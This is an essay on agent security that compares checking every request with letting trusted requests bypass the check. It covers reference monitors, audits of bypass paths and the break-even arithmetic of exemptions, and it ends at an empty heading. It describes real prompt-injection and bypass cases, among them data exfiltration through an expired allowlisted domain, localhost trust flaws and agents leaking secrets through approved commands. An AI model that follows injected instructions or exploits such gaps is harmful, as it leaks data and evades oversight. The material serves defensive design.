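# Checking every request to an AI agent system, or letting trusted requests skip the check

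## What is checked, where, and what it means to skip the check

An agent system is a language model together with the software, called the harness, that feeds it input and carries out the actions it proposes. The model only produces text. The harness holds the permissions, runs the tools (programs that search a database, say, or send an email) and passes their output back to the model, which then proposes a next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) similarly defines agentic computing as AI models that act for human users by calling tools repeatedly in a loop.

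A request is anything that asks an AI agent system to act, such as a user's message, a tool call that the model proposes or a message from another agent. Before a request takes effect, it usually goes through a check, where software or a person compares it with a policy and allows it, refuses it or sends it for review. Under uniform validation, the system applies the same policy at the same check to every request, regardless of who or what sent it. The alternative is to let some requests take a bypass path, a route to the action with a weaker check or none. The rule or model that decides which requests may take this path is the trust classifier.

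Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who argued over this choice in the early 1970s, when it concerned parts of operating systems.

### One request, from arrival to effect

For example, an online shop might have a support agent with tools to read tickets, look up customers, issue refunds and send email. The agent takes requests from customers, staff, and a billing agent, which is a second agent system that goes through invoices and asks for a correction when it finds an overcharge. The shop's policy is that a refund must match a real order, go back to the card used to pay for it, and stay under a limit.

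A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The first check can run when the harness receives the ticket, before the main model reads it. A program looks for abuse or for text that tries to steer the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, extends input checks to tool results and stored memory, since the model reads these too. In the kettle case, the model first looks up the customer, which brings in more input. The customer's record may contain a note that the customer typed into a form two years ago.

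Next the model proposes a call to the refund tool, with an order number, a card and an amount. A check on the proposed tool call runs before any money moves, and it can examine the action itself, which no input check can do. The arguments of the call matter as much as the choice of tool. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) studies a guard that receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy and the visible state of the environment. In its test set, every call that breaks the policy uses a permitted tool. In the shop, a list of permitted tools alone would let through a $4,000 refund for the $40 kettle.

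The last place for a check is on output, after the model has drafted its reply. A check there can catch another customer's address before the reply is sent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guard for agents, holds back the final reply at this point and judges it together with the tool calls that produced it. This is early enough to stop a bad answer but too late to stop a bad refund, because the tool has already sent the money.

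Defaults in commercial products can leave gaps between these places. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output. If the billing agent comes first and hands work to the support agent, the support agent's input check does not run. A companion guide from OpenAI adds that by default the input check starts alongside the model and its tool calls, so a quick tool call could finish before the check does. The documentation advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which is surely right for a system that moves money.

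### The same agent in two designs

In the first design, every proposed refund goes through a single check before it reaches the tools. The check receives the identity of whoever asked and compares the order, the card and the amount with the policy. The policy limits refunds to $100 when a customer asks, $200 when the billing agent asks and $500 when staff ask.

In the second design, the harness first looks at the sender. Customers' requests still go to the check. Requests from logged-in staff, or those that carry the billing agent's key, skip it and go straight to the tools through a trusted lane. The trust classifier is a couple of lines of configuration, and its trust signals, the evidence it uses, are a login and a key. The shop has decent reasons for this design. Staff issue refunds all day while customers wait on the phone, and the billing agent has already done its own arithmetic. On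 an ordinary day, the two designs look the same from the outside.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The first design follows the principle of complete mediation, the third of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so a nightly job that retries failed refunds has to pass the check too. They also require a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Finally, they say designers should be sceptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because remembered results must be updated whenever authority changes.

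Suppose a shop employee logs in at nine, the harness marks her session as trusted, and the shop dismisses her at noon. Unless something clears the mark, she can still issue refunds until the session ends. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the same point to agents and call for a check on each access attempt, not only the first.

Even so, some new systems remember past decisions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the operating-system calls that software engineering agents make. If a preset profile doesn't settle whether to allow a call, a language model decides, and the system stores its decision for the rest of the run. The model can also extend a permission from one resource to a parent resource, and everything under the parent inherits it. Storing decisions for exact repeats within a single run seems a modest risk, since little can have changed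 between requests. Extending permissions is harder to reconcile with complete mediation. In the shop example, permission for one customer's record would become permission for a whole folder of records that the system has never checked.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force three years before Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes a mechanism for doing the checking, called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

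Anderson's explanation of the second requirement applies directly to trusted lanes. If designers suspend the mechanism for some group of programs, those programs become "part of the security apparatus" and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this restriction. Anderson pointed out that if the operating system itself was considered the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

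In the shop, the trusted lane exempts the billing agent from the check, so the agent becomes part of the security mechanism and should be tamper-proof and completely testable. But it contains a language model, and nobody can test a language model's behaviour completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, instead treats the model as an untrusted component whose every request must go to the reference monitor.

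The "always invoked" requirement also applies to the whole system, and a designer can fail to meet it without exempting anyone on purpose. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) ran a fixed set of 15 actions against several arrangements of real controls and compared the controls' own records with what the operating-system kernel observed. One arrangement combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway in front of the tool servers. Every tool call was checked, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without any check. *guardscope* counts an action as "checked" if it crossed a point of control, whether or not the decision there was correct. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, a limitation that *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language for agents, acknowledges in its own design.

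### Four meanings of equal treatment

People who argue about uniform checking often treat four different demands as one: the same check for every request, the same depth of examination, the same permissions, and no exemptions. A design can meet some of these demands without meeting the others.

| Design for the shop | Same check | Same depth | Same permissions | No exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
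| One policy, with a $500 limit for staff and $100 for customers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One policy and one limit, but refunds over $80 also go to a person | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Two check programs, one for staff and one for customers, with identical rules | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Staff requests go straight to the refund tool | no | no | no | no |

Of the ways to treat requesters differently, giving them unequal permissions is the easiest to reconcile with checking every request, and the founding papers assume it. In the airline that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. Anderson draws a matrix with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device, and each cell lists the operations that the policy permits.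 Some users and programs have more permissions than others, but the system still checks every reference against the matrix.

The depth of checking can vary too. In a cascade, every request goes through a first check that uses little compute, and only flagged requests go on to one that uses more, so no request is exempt. The arrangement in the third row of the table also applies the rules to every request, but it is riskier. Someone is likely to eventually update the customers' program and forget the staff's, which would give staff requests an unintended bypass.

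The table leaves out the case where the shop keeps its single check but adds a rule at the top of the policy that allows any request from staff. This is still uniform validation in form, since every request reaches the check and the check consults the policy. That has some value, because the check can record each decision and the shop can withdraw the rule in one place. But the order, the card and the amount no longer affect the decision when staff ask. A reviewer can test for this by asking whether the check could refuse any refund requested under a staff identity. It could if the policy set a $500 limit, but it can't under the blanket rule, which makes the rule a bypass path that runs through the check.

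### Who sent it, and whose instructions it carries

The trusted lane relies on knowing who sent a request. This gives less assurance when the system includes a language model, because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A model takes in its operator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any document as a single sequence of text, with no reliable internal boundary between instructions and other material. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the problem. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark which parts are data, but these measures add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security,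 a confused deputy is a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf.

The Record, a news site that covered the agency's warning, gave the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line asking for an interview. The recruiter's system may carry out the line as a command, even though the applicant wrote it and the recruiter sent the request.

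The same thing can happen in the shop. A member of staff types "please deal with ticket 4417". Her login is genuine and she means no harm. The ticket contains a paragraph, written by the customer for the model to read, that asks for a refund to a different card, and the model proposes that refund. The request comes from staff but carries the customer's instructions. The trusted lane checks only who sent it, so the refund goes through. The single check would refuse this refund because the card does not match the order, but it would not detect the injection. If the paragraph had asked for an undeserved $400 refund on a real order to the right card, the request would have passed because it was within the staff limit. Uniform validation limits an injected instruction to what the policy permits, so the protection it gives depends heavily on the policy.

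The billing agent's key has the same weakness. It proves that a message came from the billing agent, but not what was in the invoices the agent had just read. Anderson worried about something similar in military networks, where computers accepted one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure. A malicious user in control of one machine might then compromise them all. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authenticating as verifying an identity and authorising as granting access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this distinction to agents, arguing that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct, and should not confer trust automatically. AWS's *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business, state that "The agent itself is not a trust boundary" and therefore apply the same defences to user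 input, stored memory, tool output and messages between agents.

The shop could track the origin of each piece of data instead of the identity of the sender. That helps, but a trusted origin doesn't mean the user has authorised how the data is used. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) assembles 50 attacks in which a tool call used a trusted argument that the user had not authorised. A check on origin alone let all 50 calls run, while the paper's own check, which also compares the arguments with a record of what the user intended, let none run. The test is small and its cases target this specific weakness, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often real attackers would find it.

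### The two claims

One argument against exempting trusted requests is that it gives attackers another way in. When every request is checked, an attacker has to get a harmful action past the policy. When trusted requests skip the check, he can try to look trusted instead, and he will choose whichever is easier. So if the check itself stays the same, an exemption can make his work easier but never harder. It also makes the login, the key, or whatever the exempt parties read an obvious target.

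Attacks on real products fit this pattern. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The product asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let one network diagnostic command run without approval, and an injected instruction caused the agent to leak secrets with it. The fix is to judge a command by its arguments and what it can reach, regardless of its reputation. In Infosecurity Magazine's report on his conference talk, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), security researcher Ariel Fogel said that allowlists, which let listed commands run without further checks, had made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved. The report gives no count of such attacks, so this is a practitioner's testimony rather than a measurement.

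Defenders of exemptions can accept nearly all of this and still object that checking has drawbacks and most requests are harmless. *AgentDoG 1.5* checks only before the final reply, partly because checking every tool call would add substantial overhead and slow the interaction. *Kairos* (2026), which itself proposes a monitor that covers every channel, argues that a monitor limited to yes or no must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through, because it can only approximate where data came from and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. In the experiment by Ameur and colleagues, a stricter rival check also stopped all 50 attacks, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks, too many for a shop's support desk. Zhang and colleagues, who favour complete mediation, accept that people tend to avoid or disable security mechanisms that are too burdensome. Saltzer and Schroeder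 included ease of use among their eight principles, and they offered all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules.

The strongest form of the objection is that if the shop's engineers don't choose a lane that skips the check, one they can document and watch, irritated staff will improvise their own, perhaps by sharing a manager's login. Which lane is worse depends on how often the check blocks harmless requests and how much harm gets through the lane, and the shop can estimate both. The complaint about speed is weaker. It is a reason not to examine a $5 refund at length, but a computer can compare $5 with a limit in no noticeable time. The complaint about false refusals is harder to answer, because a quick check can be wrong just as easily as a lengthy one, and a wrong refusal leaves the customer waiting on the phone.

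## Finding every path that skips the check

The shop can estimate what its trusted lane costs because the lane is defined in a configuration file that a reviewer can read. Many bypass paths have no such entry. They come from a default setting, a shortcut in a library or an address approved years ago, and the people who run the system may only learn about them from an outside researcher. To find them sooner, a reviewer needs an inventory of every route from an input to an action, including the check, if any, on each route.

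### Taking the inventory

Finding the paths that skip the check starts with listing the agent's inputs. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists five: user messages, tool output, messages from other agents, retrieved content such as web pages and documents, and memory. AWS asks designers to write down the control on each input and flag any input without one. It says teams most often miss retrieved content. A companion page, AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, describes five levels of maturity. Systems at the lowest level validate user messages at most and trust everything else. AWS doesn't say how many systems are at that level, and it recommends its own filtering product for the gaps, but the list of inputs is useful with any product.

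AWS's list of five surfaces is also a little short. A team working through it could easily overlook a settings file in a folder or a saved conversation, which are involved in some of the cases below. It is safer to count anything that somebody outside the team can write and that the model or the harness later reads. For the shop, that means tickets, customer records, invoices, the billing agent's messages and stored conversations.

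The next things to list are actions, meaning anything that changes a record, moves money or sends information somewhere. Teams are likely to remember the alarming actions and forget the clerical ones. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* listed ten standard actions in Agentforce, the company's platform for customer-service and sales agents, that would now need a person's confirmation because of the risk of prompt injection. They included cancelling an order and resetting a password, but also adding a comment to a case and updating a customer's contact details. An attacker who changed a contact address could receive the customer's next password reset. The change covered only standard actions. Salesforce recommended that customers also require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves, and they need a list of those actions to do so.

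The routes are easiest to trace backwards, from the action to whatever can trigger it. For refunds, a reviewer can search the shop's code for everything that calls the refund tool. The reviewer should also search for every program that holds the payment company's key, since a program with the key can issue a refund without calling the tool. Only the second search would find a nightly job that uses the key to retry failed refunds.

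Tracing should also go forwards from the action. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, recommends following the agent's output and any state the agent can influence to each later stage that has different privileges. Someone may publish the output there, or a program may load it as configuration. Meged thinks most teams audit what an agent can do and neglect what happens to the result.

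For each route, the reviewer then records which check covers it, where that check runs, who could alter the check, and who can influence what is sent along the route. The sender is rarely the only person with influence. When a member of staff asks the agent to deal with a ticket, the last entry should also include the customer who wrote the ticket. That entry should list the people who can write to the route rather than use words like "internal" or "trusted", which only record somebody's opinion of it.

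### From 123 paths to 43

An inventory of paths should end in a count, because a general belief that every request is checked can be badly wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system whose kernel, its most privileged part, contains a gateway that examines agents' tool calls. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) The paper's first version claimed that there were 123 paths from agent to system and that the gateway ruled on every request that used them. For a later version, Son built a test program that lists each path and records what checks it, if anything. The program found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43, and Son withdrew the original claim.

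| Kind of path | Total | Through the gateway | No check needed, in Son's view | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agent code | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Of the 16 paths outside the gateway, five only read information about the system and five touched no protected resource. The other six reached protected resources and, judging by their names, store and fetch data and send and receive messages. Son has scheduled checks for these six but had not added the checks when the paper came out.

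Coverage is therefore 73% of all paths, or 88% excluding the ten that Son considers harmless. A reviewer should ask for both figures, because someone else might dispute the judgement that a path needs no check. All six gaps are in one row. Every registered tool went through the gateway, so a designer who counted only tools would have reported full coverage. One arrangement that Toyoda and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

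Son wrote the system, the test program and the paper, so the count is not independent. The program also lists only the documented paths on which the agent waits for an answer, so a path nobody knew about would be missing from both columns. Still, an author has little to gain from replacing a flattering figure with a worse one, and others can examine the breakdown that comes with the new figure. A mediated path also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In Son's test of 101 tool calls, the complete gateway let through 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones.

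### Commands and domains on a list

Allowlists of commands or web domains are probably the most familiar bypass path. A listed command can do more than people expect, as the Claude Code case in the previous section shows. An entry that was right when somebody added it can also become wrong later.

In 2025, the security firm Noma found a chain of weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce, now known as ForcedLeak. An attacker could have put a prompt injection in a web enquiry form and used it to send customer data out of the company. Salesforce had a list of domains to which data could go, but one of them had expired and was for sale for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Whoever bought it could have received the data, because the domain was still on the list. Noma told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that without this gap the theft of data "would have been impossible".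 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the flaw was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and Salesforce fixed it by securing the domain again and enforcing a list of trusted web addresses.

This exemption could become unsafe without anyone at Salesforce making a new mistake. The domain's registration lapsed while its entry stayed on the list, and a check that only compares names can't detect that. Recovering the domain fixes only that entry. Each of the others needs a named owner, a reason, and a date by which the owner must confirm it or the system removes it. A scheduled job can also check whether the company still holds the domains it lists as its own.

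Domains where the public can post are harder to allowlist safely. If a shop permits a file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there without buying anything. Meged made a similar point to Help Net Security, saying that a pre-approved domain isn't safe if it serves content an attacker controls. The fix is to check what is being sent and which account will receive it, as well as the site's name.

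### Callers on the same machine

Another common exemption covers requests from the company's own network or from the same computer. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became very popular in early 2026, had several such exemptions. It runs on the user's machine, where a program called the gateway receives connections and passes commands to the agent. By default the gateway listened only on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself, and its designers assumed that any connection from that address came from one of the user's own programs.

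Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 2026) reported two exemptions that rested on this assumption. The gateway neither limited nor logged wrong password guesses from local callers, and it approved new devices from localhost without asking the user. But a web page open in the user's browser can also connect to localhost, so the gateway treated any site the user visited as local. In a demonstration, Oasis's researchers took control of an agent from an unrelated website. Oasis sells access management for agents, so it has a reason to play up such a finding, but OpenClaw's team rated it high severity and released a fix within 24 hours.

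The same assumption had already caused a security flaw in another part of the product. OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a plugin that receives chat messages. The plugin accepted any caller with a local address without asking for the password. Some users run OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a server that forwards outside traffic, typically over a local connection. Requests from anywhere on the internet then reached the plugin with a local address. The plugin was off by default, so the flaw affected only people who had turned it on and exposed it through a proxy. The developers fixed the flaw by requiring the password from every caller.

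More cases followed. OSV's *CVE-2026-35634* (2026) describes how Canvas, a part of the gateway, let local requests through without checking their access token until a March release fixed it. Corgea's *OpenClaw* records a local route on which callers other than the owner could skip the owner-only tool policy and the hooks that run before each tool call. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) reported that a program on the same machine could forge identity details that only the proxy should supply, a kind of false trust signal covered in the section on judging trust. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, the repaired version refuses proxied requests from a local address unless the operator opts in.

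That makes five advisories on one product in about five months, all involving a local caller that got more trust than it should have. Each repair seems sensible, and OpenClaw's developers made at least one of them quickly, but fixing the chat plugin doesn't fix Canvas. A reviewer who finds one exemption for local callers should search the code for every other place that tests for a local address, and record them all as one inventory entry with several locations. An address only shows where the last leg of a connection began. The user's own programs can store and present a token like any other caller, so requiring one from every caller adds little work here.

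### Stored conversations and old approvals

Many harnesses save a conversation so that the agent can resume it later. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that a saved conversation can hold tool calls as well as text. In the Python version, if the last message in the history supplied to the agent is a tool call, the agent runs that tool without first calling the model, so whoever wrote the message has chosen the tool and its arguments.

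Reviewers can easily miss this because people usually assume that every tool call comes from the model. A check on the model's output doesn't cover this call, but a check attached to the tool does. Strands recommends that the application build the history itself and store it where only the application can write. An application that must accept history from its callers can repeatedly strip tool calls from the end until the last message contains none. Strands acknowledges that this closes only the direct route, since a false tool result elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model. The inventory's entry for memory should therefore name everyone who can write to the store.

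Stored approvals raise a related problem, though vendors and their critics disagree about whether it is a fault. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, objects to how three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) remember that a user trusts a folder. The approval covers every later change to every file in the folder, whoever makes it. Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026, and all three closed the report as not a bug. Google replied that the behaviour was intended.

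A user who approves a folder can only look at the files as they are then, and a colleague or a stranger may later add one that tells the agent what to run. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results applies directly. The vendors do have a reason not to ask about every change, since files in a software project change all day and users would soon stop reading the question. A reasonable compromise would be to store a fingerprint of the few files that can change the agent's settings or make it run something along with the approval, and to ask again when one of them changes. These files probably change far less often than the rest of the project, so the extra questions should be rare.

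### Checks inside software the agent controls

A check can work correctly and still protect nothing if it runs in a place the attacker controls. The project behind Agent Assembly, a security layer for agents, found this fault in its own design. Agent Assembly's *Trust boundaries* explains that developers build a small client library into their agent, and the library passes events to a separate program called the runtime. On one fast route, only the client library scanned for passwords and keys. The runtime, which the project did trust, forwarded whatever it received without scanning it. If someone had removed or replaced the library, secrets would have passed through unscanned.

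Son argues that any safety library running inside the agent's own process has the same fault. The library runs with the agent's privileges, so the process can undo anything the library enforces, however well the library is written.

Agent Assembly fixed this by having the runtime scan every event, whatever the client has done. The client still scans events as an early warning, but it can't mark them as scanned, and the runtime would ignore such a mark anyway. Both use the same scanner, but the runtime's scan is authoritative because the agent can't reach it. The developers left the client's scan in place until the runtime's was working.

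The runtime's code lists the kinds of event explicitly, with no catch-all case, so a developer who adds a new field that might hold a secret must decide how to treat it before the program will compile. The project reports that its own tests confirm all this. If only the chat page in the customer's browser enforces a refund limit, the shop should list that limit in the inventory as "none".

### Trust passed from one stage to the next

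Each case so far has one weak spot. In July 2026, Meged described to Help Net Security a fault in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that is visible only when two stages are examined together. He had tested the agents in the companies' own code repositories, with the settings the companies ship or recommend. Early in the process, the harness classified a command as read-only or a domain as pre-approved, and later stages relied on that classification without checking whether it still held for them. Approving a read-only command looks reasonable because it changes nothing on the machine, but the command can disclose a secret if the next stage posts the command's output on a public page.

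Anthropic repaired its product several times. Meged said the repairs were not inadequate or lazy, and that each closed the specific hole he had reported. But each repair also changed what counted as safe, which showed him where to look next, and in the final round he could still recover secrets. He thinks rewarding researchers for one bug at a time encourages this, because the company can close each report without changing the underlying design. The problem with OpenAI's agent was that several stages shared a workspace, where one stage could write something that the next treated as trusted context. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* identifies AGENTS.md, a writable file of standing instructions for the agent, as part of the problem.

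Most of this rests on interviews with a researcher whose firm works in the field. He went looking for this kind of fault, so finding it in three out of three cases is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. The evidence is better for one of the three, Gemini CLI. Google published its own advisory on the flaw in April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0.

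The advisory covers two faults. When Gemini CLI ran without a person at the keyboard, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if the folder held changes that a stranger had submitted for review. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the detailed part of the operator's allowlist, so an operator who had permitted one harmless shell command had in effect permitted all of them. A reviewer who read only the settings file would have recorded a check that didn't exist. To catch this, the reviewer has to send a request that the check should refuse and see whether it is refused.

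Google's fix requires the operator to trust a folder explicitly before the program loads its settings, and it applies the allowlist in automatic mode too. Google warned that some existing workflows would fail as a result, possibly without an error message. It also kept an exemption for operators who handle only trusted input, such as changes from known collaborators. They can set a variable that trusts the folder. The exemption still judges material by its sender, as the shop's trusted lane does, but a person now has to choose it in writing, and a reviewer can search for it.

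Meged proposes that each stage check again when it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier stage's label. The later section on building the check explains how to bind a decision to the exact call it was made for. In the inventory, a label such as "read-only" should always appear with the next stage it applies to.

### The support agent's inventory

In the shop's second design, the one with the trusted lane, the procedure finds more than the two exemptions the engineers chose. Searching for the payment key turns up the nightly retry job, which relies on whatever decision let the refund through the first time. Listing the inputs turns up the store of saved conversations, assuming the shop's harness handles it as Strands does. Following the actions forwards shows that the model can send email through a tool before it writes its final reply to the customer, and the output check reads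 only that reply.

Five of the seven routes in the table end in a refund, but the refund policy is checked on only one of them. The other four need much the same fix, which is to put the policy check where they all meet, just before a request reaches the payment company.

| Route | Who can influence what travels on it | Check on it now | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket to refund | The customer | Refund policy | None |
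| Staff request to refund | Staff, and any customer whose ticket they open | None | Apply the refund policy |
| Billing agent's message to refund | Anyone who can write an invoice that the agent reads | None | Apply the refund policy |
| Nightly retry to refund | Anyone whose earlier refund failed | None | Apply the policy again at each retry |
| Saved conversation to refund | Anyone who can write to the store | None | Let only the application write to the store, and apply the refund policy |
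| Customer lookup to final reply | The customer, through the ticket or an old note on the record | Output check for other customers' details | Limit the lookup to the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Email tool to any address | The customer, by the same means | None | Check the recipient and the text before sending |

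## Working out what an exemption costs

The inventory recommends applying the refund policy to every route to a refund. The staff who use the trusted lane will probably object, and they may be right. Suppose the shop employs one fraud reviewer. If she no longer had to review staff refunds, she could review customers' refunds more carefully, and fewer bad refunds might get through overall. An exemption can therefore improve security in principle, but whether it does depends on four numbers.

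### The break-even point

The shop has a fixed budget for checking, say the reviewer's working day. It can spread this budget over every refund request, or exempt some and use the whole budget on the rest. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hypothetical value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Chance that the trust classifier sends an attack down the bypass path | unknown |
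| m_b | Miss rate on the bypass path | 100% |
| m_g | Miss rate on the remaining traffic, which gets the whole budget | 5% |
| m_u | Miss rate if the same budget covers all traffic | 10% |

With the exemption, attacks succeed at this rate:

b × m_b + (1 − b) × m_g

Without it, they succeed at the rate m_u. As long as m_b is higher than m_g, the exemption is safer only if

b < (m_u − m_g) / (m_b − m_g)

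The top of the fraction is how much the check improves when the budget is concentrated. The bottom is how much more often an attack succeeds in the lane than at the improved check. With the values in the table, the break-even point is 5 divided by 95, or about 5.3%, so the exemption makes the shop safer if fewer than one attack in 19 gets into the lane. At b = 2%, attacks succeed 6.9% of the time, compared with 10% without the exemption. At b = 10%, they succeed 14.5% of the time.

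If a partial check stops half the attacks on the lane, m_b falls to 50% and the break-even point rises to about 11%. That figure is slightly too high, because the partial check uses part of the same budget. If this raised m_g from 5% to 6%, the break-even point would be about 9%.

All these values are invented to show the arithmetic (the review of Claude Code's permission tiers has measured figures for a deployed agent).

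### Attacks that look for the lane

The easiest mistake with this formula is to use the wrong number for b, which is the share of attacks that come through the trusted lane. Staff send 40% of all refund requests, but that figure doesn't affect b. Counting past attacks can also give the wrong value. Suppose the shop reviews last year's 200 attempted frauds and finds that four came through the trusted lane. That makes b 2%, well below the break-even point, but most of those 200 people didn't know the lane existed. If more attackers learn about it and b rises to 30%, attacks succeed 33.5% of the time, more than three times the rate without the exemption.

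If an attacker can freely choose which route to take, b equals 1 and the comparison is between m_b and m_u. The exemption is then no worse than uniform checking only if the lane's own check is at least as good as the uniform one, in which case the lane is hardly exempt.

Airport security gives a rough idea of how much b in practice can differ from its estimate. American airports used a computer system to pick out suspicious passengers for extra searches. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, cite an estimate that such a system would pick out 90 to 96% of terrorists, which would put b between 4 and 10%. On 11 September 2001, the system flagged six of the 19 hijackers and missed 13, or 68%. (Three of the 13 were stopped for extra checks anyway because of their travel documents.) Martonosi and Barnett suspect that even this result overstates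 how well the system works. The hijackers had made trial runs and knew that the extra search didn't threaten their plans, so they had little reason to avoid it. These figures come from only one plot, but the people in it had prepared.

Both designs are more likely to fail against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the uniform check. Against the design with the lane, at b = 2%, the chance is 51%, so an attacker who tries blindly still does worse against the exemption.

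An attacker who finds a way into the lane, though, can use it again and succeed every time. So can someone who finds a hole in the uniform check, but he has to send harmful requests to find it, and the check refuses and records nine out of ten. If the shop locks an account after three refusals, he has a 27% chance of succeeding with that account. Someone looking for the lane can send harmless requests and watch how the system treats them, which produces no refusals for the shop to notice.

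### The carnival booth

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, made this argument about the airport system, then called CAPS. It gave each passenger a secret score based on ticket purchases and flagged those with the highest scores for a thorough search. Passengers could tell when their bags had been searched, so a terrorist group could send members on ordinary flights with nothing to hide and learn which of them the system didn't flag. The title refers to the fairground stall that invites passers-by to step up and see whether they win.

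Their arithmetic compares two ways to use the same staff, who can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One airport chooses all 8% at random. The other chooses 6% by score and 2% at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and the ordinary metal detector catches 25%, figures that they admit are arbitrary. The random airport catches 29%. The profiling airport does better than this as long as the score flags more than 6% of attackers, which sounds easy. But an attacker who knows that his score is low faces only the 2% random search, and the airport catches him 26% of the time. (The paper calls the difference four percentage points, though its own figures give three.)

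In the formula, people who don't get the thorough check take the bypass path, with m_b at 75%, m_g at 25% and m_u at 71%. The break-even value of b is high, at 92%, because the ordinary check still covers everyone and the thorough one reaches so few people. Almost any profile should keep b below that, but probing raises it to 98%.

A group can make only a limited number of trial flights, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of flights. Profiling did worse than random searches once the group waited until a member had flown four times without being flagged, and by six flights the score was useless. More accurate profiles made little difference. The real scores were confidential, so they assumed the scores followed bell curves.

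The argument assumes that people can tell how the system has classified them, that a trial run carries no risk, and that the classification stays much the same between the trial and the attack. It also assumes that the group has enough varied members, with the money and patience to keep trying.

Martonosi and Barnett point out two more conditions. The system must rate each member independently, with no sign that they know one another, and the group must not give up when members are flagged. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile flags him with 60% probability. A flagged attacker succeeds 15% of the time and an unflagged one 80%, so without a trial run he estimates his chance at 41% and attacks. With a trial run, he learns whether the system flags him and gives up if it does. He then attacks in only 40% of cases, and the overall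 chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

This reply shows that probing can backfire, and Martonosi and Barnett add that the same can happen with a group. Whether it does depends on the numbers, and in this example a single accomplice whom the system rates independently is enough to reverse the result. The chance that at least one of the two passes unflagged is 64%. Multiplying that by 80% gives 51%, which is worse for the airport than no probing.

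### The square root of risk

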